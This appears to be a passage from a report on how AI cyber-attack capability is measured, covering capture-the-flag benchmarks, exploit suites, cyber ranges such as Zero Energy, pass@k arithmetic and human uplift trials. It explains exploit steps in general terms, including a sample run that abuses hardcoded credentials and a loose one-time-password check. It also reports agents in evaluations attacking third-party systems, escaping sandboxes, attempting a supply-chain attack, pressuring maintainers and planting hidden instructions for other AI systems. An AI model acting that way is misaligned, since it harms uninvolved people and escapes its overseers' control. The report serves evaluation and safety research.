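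Work that adds security knowledge to models has a similar limitation. *MiST* (2026) trains a model on security material and evaluates it mostly with multiple-choice tasks, so higher scores on those tasks wouldn't show that the model had become better at hacking.

A convincing experiment would start with an open-weight model that can solve perhaps half of a CTF set. Researchers would remove security knowledge from one copy and a similar amount of unrelated knowledge from another, then test both copies and the original. If only the first copy got worse at hacking, that would show that the knowledge in the quiz matters for hacking. Repeating the test with web search would show whether that copy could look up what it had lost. No one seems to have published this experiment yet.

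### Two studies of novices in biology

The closest comparison from another field is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which biology novices worked on difficult computer-based problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

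Novices made a large gain with AI, answering just over 17 percent of questions correctly compared with about 5 percent without it, or about three and a half times as many. The reported claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate uses an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

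With only nine successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect on completion precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of 2.6 times. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

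The two studies used different participants and tasks, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference. Good advice can fail to help even in a written planning exercise. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with or without a model's help. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as expert-level across these domains, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

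The gap between computer tests and real work is probably smaller in cyber than in biology. A biology novice has to handle equipment, keep cells free of contamination and sometimes wait days to learn that something went wrong. A chatbot can explain lab work but can't do it. Much of a cyberattack consists of typing commands and reading the results, which an AI agent can do itself, and it can often correct a failed command within seconds.

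Leaving more of the work to the model may even improve the result. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the models scored 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent. The novices sometimes failed to get the best answer out of the model or to recognize it. An agent that acts on its own answers avoids part of that problem, but its mistakes may have worse consequences outside a test. A failed command that wastes a few seconds on a practice machine could alert defenders on a company's network.

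## Capture-the-flag tasks and exploit benchmarks

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and exploit benchmarks require an agent to carry out an attack, so a high score on them is much better evidence of hacking skill than a high multiple-choice score. The score can still be misleading because it depends on what the agent knows at the start and how many attempts the evaluator counts.

### One run from start to finish

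*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a task called MOTP, in which the target is a web server whose login page asks for a username, a password and one-time passwords. The agent's prompt contains the server's address and the goal of capturing the flag there. The agent works on a separate Kali Linux machine and has a copy of the website's code. The copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the server to get the real one.

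In a successful run, the agent reads the code for the login page and finds that the programmer left the username and password in it (both are "admin"). In another file, it notices that the check on one-time passwords compares values too loosely and will accept "true" in place of the right number. It uses these to log in and retrieve the flag. A run scores 1 if the agent submits the right flag, and 0 if it submits a wrong one or runs out of steps first.

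All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In a sample run on MOTP, GPT-4o couldn't name the file with the faulty check, but it got the flag after the next question named the file. Partial credit of this kind therefore measures how well a model does with guidance.

### What the agent knows in advance

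UK AISI has its own suite of 96 self-contained tasks in four tiers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the tiers by the experience a person would typically need. The lowest tier suits people with a technical background but little security experience, such as data analysts. Apprentice tasks correspond to roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones are at expert level.

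Three other benchmarks use flaws in real software that developers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 test cases built from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel.

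| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A goal, some files and often a server to attack | Submitting the flag |
| AISI's suite | A goal and a self-contained target | Submitting the flag |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw and the code from before the fix | An input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one |
| ExploitBench | A description, the code and the fix itself | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running code of the attacker's choice |
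| ExploitGym | A description, the code and an input that triggers the flaw | Getting a flag that only unauthorized code can reach, by means of the intended flaw |

CyberGym requires only a crash, which may be a long way from a working attack. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards one, using a ladder of 16 capabilities. These run from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash and gaining limited control of V8's memory, to escaping the sandbox (a layer of protection around that memory) and taking over the program. In the first results, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37. But in the main set-up, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on none. The two models would have looked fairly similar if the benchmark had measured only whether they triggered the flaws.

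ExploitGym also has an AI judge read the record of each successful run and decide whether the agent used the flaw the task specified. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it used a different flaw for the other 90. The stricter count makes it easier to compare models on the same problem. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher number may be more relevant for judging danger.

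The main ExploitGym results also come from targets with some standard defenses switched off. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with those defenses on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

### How scores have risen

In 2024, the best agents on Cybench solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI measured a 73 percent success rate on them for Mythos Preview, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. On AISI's narrower tests, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four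 or five months earlier.

The best result in the original CyberGym paper was 22 percent, but Epoch AI now suspects that this benchmark, too, is essentially saturated. About 5 percent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect agent might not score 100 percent.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking, partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the other tests available. Some of the comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

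ExploitBench was hard for only a short time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the scoring rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a perfect score means the model ran its own code at least once in five attempts for each of the 41 flaws. OpenAI has also retired its internal CTF suite, which it considers saturated.

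Some of that perfect score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different V8 vulnerability by its catalogue number and used it to break in. An attacker could do the same only against a badly outdated browser.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, *GPT-6 Astra* reports 39.0 percent for Astra and 5.5 percent for Sol. Astra's fall from 100 to 39 percent reflects more than memorization, because the newer test also includes attacks on complete releases of Chrome, requires the agent to use the specified flaw, and may include some flaws that don't allow an attacker to run code.

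That last problem affects ExploitGym too. Its designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can lead to a full exploit, so Astra's score of 42.4 percent could be about two-thirds of the highest possible score.

### Time horizons and a combined index

Scores from different years are hard to compare when the tests keep changing. A time horizon expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. One common way to estimate it is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

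P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the expert's time in minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80 percent reliability is the value of t where the curve passes through 0.8, which is 2^((a − ln 4) / b). If a is 4 and b is 0.6, for example, the horizon is about 20 minutes at 80 percent reliability and about 100 minutes at 50 percent, so a headline figure means little without its reliability level.

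AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

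It is unclear how much better, because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon for the newest models. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

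Epoch AI combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. Indexes of this type assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, which are fitted to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks. On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

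Epoch AI's index includes Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's suite, but no knowledge quiz. A model could answer every WMDP-Cyber question correctly without raising its score on the index. The closest thing to a quiz is probably NL2Bash, in which models turn plain instructions into computer commands. Leaving out quizzes seems reasonable, since Epoch AI wanted to know how well models build exploits.

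### One attempt or sixteen

The components of the Cyber-ECI don't all count success in the same way. Most are averages over single attempts (pass@1), but one is a pass@8 score, one a pass@12 and one a pass@16. If a model has the same chance p of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 56 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts (pass@16). To estimate pass@k, evaluators often run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a success. The formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. OpenAI has reported pass@12 from 16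 attempts, in which case a single lucky success gives a task a score of 75 percent.

The simple formula works for one task but not for a score averaged over many tasks. Suppose a model scores 5 percent on a set of 20 tasks. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving each task, its pass@16 will be about 56 percent. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, its pass@16 will still be 5 percent.

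On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7 percent within four attempts. If each attempt had a 55.9 percent chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96 percent within four. It therefore probably failed many of the same tasks on every attempt.

Whether pass@k is the right measure for an attacker depends on what happens after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. An attacker cracking a stolen file of scrambled passwords can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, and will know at once when an attempt succeeds. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, so for targets like that Wei and colleagues count only one attempt.

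Many targets are less strict than this, so it helps to include the risk of being caught. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack. The probability of succeeding within k attempts is then:

p × (1 − q^k) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and no risk of detection, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 56 percent of the time. If each failure also has a 20 percent chance of alerting the defenders, that figure drops to 21 percent. Further attempts add little, because the defenders have usually noticed by then.

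An attack may allow many tries at one stage and only one at another. A criminal who wants to exploit a browser can install the same version at home, let an agent try until the money runs out, and then use the finished exploit once on a victim. Pass@k suits the development stage, but success against the victim depends on how reliable the exploit is. Lee and Brumley account for this by crediting a capability only if it works in three rounds with different memory layouts, however many tries the agent needed to achieve it.

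Retrying is also getting cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. It found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

Scores also depend on the limits set on each attempt. OpenAI says that Sol scored 5.5 percent on the newer V8 flaws partly because of a cap of 300 turns (each turn is one round of thinking and one command), and that the model scored 11.5 percent when it hit fewer limits. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours, when the standard test stops. A short limit can therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

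### What a solved task leaves out

A high CTF score is good evidence that a model can carry out attacks by itself on bounded tasks that the evaluator knows are solvable. The bounds and the guarantee of a solution each make the task easier than a real attack.

The agent doesn't have to choose a target, because the prompt contains its address. It also seldom has to decide whether to give up. Every Cybench task comes with a working solution, which the designers use to check that the task is solvable, so an agent has good reason to keep trying after its first ten ideas fail.

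ExploitGym includes some flaws that can't be exploited, but a model that correctly stops working on one scores zero, the same as a model that wrongly gives up on an exploitable flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and it averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Some of those decisions were probably wrong, since Opus 4.6 solved at least eight tasks that Opus 4.7 didn't, but others may have been right.

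Agents that reach a dead end can also attack systems outside the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of the assigned target. Sol, without its safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

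CTF tasks mostly test one skill at a time, and UK AISI says this is true even of its expert tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can link many steps together.

Ordinary CTF tasks also have no defenders, so they don't test whether an agent can avoid detection. Separate tests of stealth suggest that this is an important gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of short tasks on three skills. Average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra, but success in evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

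### Testing on flaws nobody planted

Irregular designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to remove the hint that a solution exists. It uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent gets a verifiable goal, such as running code on a database server, but Irregular hasn't planted a weakness or worked out a route in advance. To succeed, the agent may have to discover a new vulnerability or find a way to use a known one in a realistic set-up.

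| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three of the lower levels. The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't seem to match how hard the challenges are for these models. The zero scores on the Elite challenges are weak evidence of a firm limit, because there are only seven challenges at that level. A model with a 35 percent chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

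The successes are much more convincing than those on older benchmarks. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system and exploited it to run code on the server. The flaw was previously unknown, so Astra can't have memorized the answer. Some of the targets were still easier than real ones. For example, Irregular had turned off a sandbox that would normally have contained Astra's successful attack on a browser's JavaScript engine.

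An agent that fails a CTF task, such as one in Cybench, has missed something, but a failed FrontierCyber challenge is harder to interpret because there may have been no flaw the agent could use. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so 86 out of 226 is more useful for comparing Astra with Sol than for judging how close Astra is to perfect. The agent also still starts with a target and a goal that someone else chose. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) applied a similar idea to a simulated network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

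Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI saw one when its own experts gave Astra far more time. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once, and the experts were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox, but that build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This proves that the attack is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often Astra would manage it.

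## Cyber ranges and attacks of many steps

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine skills that capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one at a time. In "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network, the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, this takes reconnaissance, exploitation, password theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering across several machines. Many of these actions are useful only because they make later steps possible. An agent might find a password hours before it needs it, then have to remember it and work out where to use it.

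The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. That figure is rough, since the institute's paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the time at 14 hours for an expert.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of succeeding at every step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing n steps is then:

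P(complete) = pⁿ

Over 32 steps, an agent that is 95 percent reliable at each step finishes 19 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent reliable finishes 72 percent of the time. These two agents would differ by only 4 points on a test of single steps. A small improvement on short tasks can therefore come with a sudden jump in how often an agent completes a cyber range.

Real runs differ from this model, often in the agent's favor. An agent whose command fails usually sees an error message and can try again. If an agent with a 95 percent chance of success at each step gets one independent second try per step, that chance rises to 99.75 percent, and the agent completes all 32 steps 92 percent of the time. An agent may also find another route through the network. With two independent 32-step routes, each with a 19 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 35 percent.

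As with repeated attempts at a CTF task, retrying doesn't help when the agent lacks the skill. A 30 percent completion rate could mean that an agent is about 96 percent reliable at each of the 32 steps, or that it is perfect at 31 of them and succeeds at the other one 30 percent of the time. An evaluator could tell these cases apart from the logs, because in the second case every failed run would stop at the same step. Agents can also make mistakes they can't undo, such as locking an account they need later.

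### Average progress and complete attacks

UK AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones ten times. The model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack three times, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing models, especially before any of them can finish an attack. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8, but both would have scored zero on a count of completed attacks.

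But the steps are not equally hard, so completing 22 of 32 doesn't mean that a model has done 69 percent of the work. In AISI's paper, the best single run also reached 22 steps, or about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of expert work. By that estimate, the first 22 steps take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last 10 about 48.

The three completions are good evidence that Mythos Preview can carry out this attack from start to finish without help, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

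Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone with no hacking skill who relies on the agent for everything needs it to complete the attack. A skilled attacker might take over when the agent gets stuck, using the passwords it has already collected, so an agent that reliably gets through 22 steps could be valuable to them even if it never completes an attack.

### The effect of the computing budget

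Agents complete more steps when they can use more tokens. In AISI's paper, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59 percent, and the person running the agent needed no extra technical skill. The gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If the trend continued, it would need a billion tokens to average 22 steps, which Mythos Preview did with 100 million.

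Runs this long produce more text than a model can consider at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. A poor summary could omit a password the agent needs later. Some failures on a range may therefore come from the software rather than a lack of hacking skill.

Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. It completed the range three times within that limit, and its seven failures don't rule out success for an attacker who used more tokens.

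### Cooling Tower and CyScenarioBench

UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. The best models in AISI's paper completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed to finish, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

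When an agent stops partway through a long attack chain, the run provides no information about how it would handle the later steps. Evaluators can start some runs further along, or supply the result of a failed step, as Meta did in its Hack The Box test. These runs reveal more about individual skills but don't show whether the model can complete an attack by itself.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models at three levels: a single task, a path of several linked steps, and a campaign with several possible routes. A model that passes the single tasks but fails the path probably has trouble ordering its actions or recovering from its errors. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents. It works out what the attackers decided and what limited them, records the possible routes in a diagram called an attack tree, and then builds a new network for the model to attack.

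Some scenarios include simulated employees the agent can try to deceive, and others require it to extract a password from a meeting recording. The scenarios also include monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private, which prevents models from memorizing them but also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the simulated employees are. The company acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a working organization and that the benchmark does not yet fully cover several agents working together. This omission matters more now that OpenAI's experts have let Astra direct dozens of helpers.

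### Zero Energy

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network, and AISI planted a route through it. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route.

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that its designers considered how attackers might get in and tried to stop them.

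| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solved run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range, not attacking it. A fair comparison would need the times of human attackers on the same network.

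Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. They formed ideas about where the network might be weak, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This result is more convincing than a completion of The Last Ones because the models had to find routes that the designers had tried to rule out.

Astra's success shows that a route through Zero Energy exists, so the lack of one can't explain Sol's failure. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, Sol's average success rate was 94 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 100 percent, so it would have been hard to predict from those tasks how far apart the two models would be on Zero Energy. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded on the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

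Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, which is still high. But all twelve runs were on one network, so they are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat Zero Energy again and much weaker evidence of how it would do on other companies' networks. One run on each of twelve networks would be better evidence of that.

### From Zero Energy to a real company

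Several conditions of the test make real attacks look easier or harder than they would be.

| Condition | Effect on a forecast of real attacks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for ordinary customers, but closer for someone who can get around the safeguards |
| No security team responding | Too high wherever people watch the network |
| Unintended access to internal systems | Too high for attacks from outside, but closer for attacks that start with a foothold |
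| No internet access | Too low |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way |

A misconfiguration let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had planned. They had no login details, but their position was similar to that of an intruder who already had a foothold. The extra access weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside. It matters less for attacks in which a person first tricks an employee or buys a stolen password, then hands over to the agent. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

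The effect of network size is harder to interpret. A large company has more machines that might be badly configured, but an intruder also has to search through more of them to find anything valuable. Real employees help intruders when they reuse passwords and click on malicious links, but they also notice when their computers behave strangely.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' ability, since more time or internet access could only have helped. But 12 out of 12 is not a floor for the success rate against real companies, because an alert security team might stop most of the attacks. We can't correct the figure for these conditions because nobody has measured the size of each effect.

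### Realism and safety

AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests because capable human attackers have it. In July 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It left internet access on and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behavior.

CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI found 19 cases, across 10 of those runs, of agents taking unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, or tampering with software that other people will install. CyberScoop describes attempts to pressure a software project's maintainers into approving a change, and hidden instructions placed where other AI systems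 might read and follow them. Some agents left public notes for one another.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from their test environment. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did escape a sandbox that summer, then broke into another company's servers and stole confidential information. OpenAI also describes an incident that summer in which a configuration mistake let models reach the internet during Irregular's tests, which were supposed to be offline. Irregular confirms in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models then took offensive action against real systems.

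*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent that does poorly on hard exploit tasks may therefore still be unsafe to connect to the internet.

AISI has since removed internet access from its evaluations. This protects people who never agreed to take part, but it also makes the test less realistic, because a real intruder can look up a vulnerability published that morning, download a tool, study employees' public profiles or attack one of the company's suppliers. Success is stronger evidence of ability when the model has no internet access, but failure does less to show that the model is harmless. Older results are also no longer strictly comparable with new ones.

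Evaluators could restore some of what the agents have lost by providing offline copies of manuals, vulnerability databases and common software. They could also simulate websites and staff, as Irregular does. Imitating the whole internet is much harder, and the supply-chain attack in July depended on a part of it that the designers probably hadn't thought to include.

The AI industry is debating whether to run cyber tests online, according to Insurance Journal, after a generation in which technology firms kept risky software in isolation. A more limited option is to let agents attack real networks with the owners' consent, as human penetration testers do. UK AISI has said it will track how AI-assisted penetration testing performs on real systems. However, an agent that leaves the agreed network could harm people who haven't consented.

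### Ranges with active defenders

Nobody tried to stop the agents on UK AISI's first two ranges, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people responding to them. In April 2026, AISI said it was planning ranges with active monitoring, real-time responses to attacks, and software that watches each machine for suspicious behavior.

A defended range could measure whether an agent reaches its goal before the defenders stop it, how long they take to notice it, and whether it can get back in after they remove it. Multiplying probabilities across steps is more appropriate for detection than for skill, because an agent can retry a failed command but can't undo an alarm. Suppose two agents reach the same goal, one in 32 actions and the other in 200, and would both get full marks on an undefended range. If each action has a 2 percent chance of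 alerting the defenders, the first agent has a 52 percent chance of going unnoticed and the second has a 2 percent chance.

Adding defenders could change which models look most dangerous. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection, so its lead might shrink on a network with good monitoring. But it might finish the attack before defenders reacted.

A test against human defenders is hard to repeat. An evaluator can reset a simulated network before each run, but not the defenders, who get tired and learn the agent's habits, so the twelfth run isn't the same test as the first. They also know that an attack is coming, unlike staff who spend most of their time dismissing false alarms. If the range has no real users, an intruder has little ordinary activity to hide in, which makes detection easier still. Twelve runs of 15 hours each would also take up 180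 hours of a whole team's time.

AI defenders would be cheaper than human ones, who can also get bored. But an agent's score would then depend on how good the defending model was, and scores from before and after an upgrade to the defender would not be comparable. AI defenders might also be unrealistically fast. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Many companies would not let a program disconnect an important server without a person's approval, so a range that let AI defenders do this could make attacks look less dangerous than they are.

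As a compromise, evaluators could keep a few fixed defenses for several years, perhaps one purely automated and one run by a particular AI model, and report an agent's results against each. They could also record the alerts from an undefended run and ask security analysts afterward when they would have stepped in. That would cost much less than a live team, but it couldn't show how the agent would have reacted once someone started cutting off its access.

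## Trials that give people AI and measure what they achieve

Quizzes, CTF tasks and cyber ranges score a model, while a human uplift trial scores people. A person's uplift on a hacking challenge is the difference between the result they would get with AI and the result they would get without it. Researchers can observe only one of these results, because someone who has already solved a challenge with AI can't start fresh on it without AI.

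Random assignment gets around this problem for groups. If a coin toss decides who gets AI, the two groups will on average have the same mix of talent, experience and motivation, so the people without AI show roughly how the others would have done without it. The calculation is then a subtraction:

Estimated uplift = success rate of everyone assigned AI − success rate of everyone assigned no AI

Some people given AI will ignore it. Leaving them out would make the comparison unfair, because the remaining AI users would probably be more motivated than the group without AI. Including everyone lets the trial estimate the effect of having access to AI, which is what a developer controls when it decides whether to release a model.

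Meta ran an early cyber trial in 2024 as part of CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests for language models. Most trials of AI uplift are small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues covered in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16, for commercial or security reasons.

### Choices that shape the estimate

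A trial estimates uplift for particular people using particular models on particular tasks, so two careful trials can disagree without either being wrong.

Realistic participants are hard to find because criminals don't volunteer for research. Most of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct invitations. Participants' skill with AI matters as well as their skill at hacking. Skill with AI changes as people get used to chatbots, so a novice in 2026 may get more out of the same model than a novice did in 2024.

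Letting the control group use the internet makes the baseline realistic, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines increasingly include AI. Members of the control group may also use a commercial chatbot at home or exchange tips with someone in the AI group. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI, and everyone in the AI group uses it, the trial measures only (1 − c) times the true gain. For example, if a quarter of the control group does so, a true gain of 20 points is measured as 15. But AI summaries in search results arguably belong in a realistic baseline, since attackers have them too.

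Researchers also have to choose which models to test and keep them unchanged during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the exact version, because a developer may update a chatbot halfway through. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded from a biology trial that rigorous long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules. It proposed a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether quicker tests predict what people achieve. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost.

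A trial's time limit can determine whether it shows uplift. Suppose a novice needs ten hours to break into a practice server alone and five hours with AI. In an eight-hour trial, the novice would succeed only with AI. The novice would fail with or without AI in a four-hour trial and succeed with or without it in a twelve-hour trial, so neither trial would show uplift unless it also measured speed or partial progress.

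*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. A volunteer paid a fixed fee may give up on a task that a criminal expecting a ransom would keep working on.

### The RAND trial

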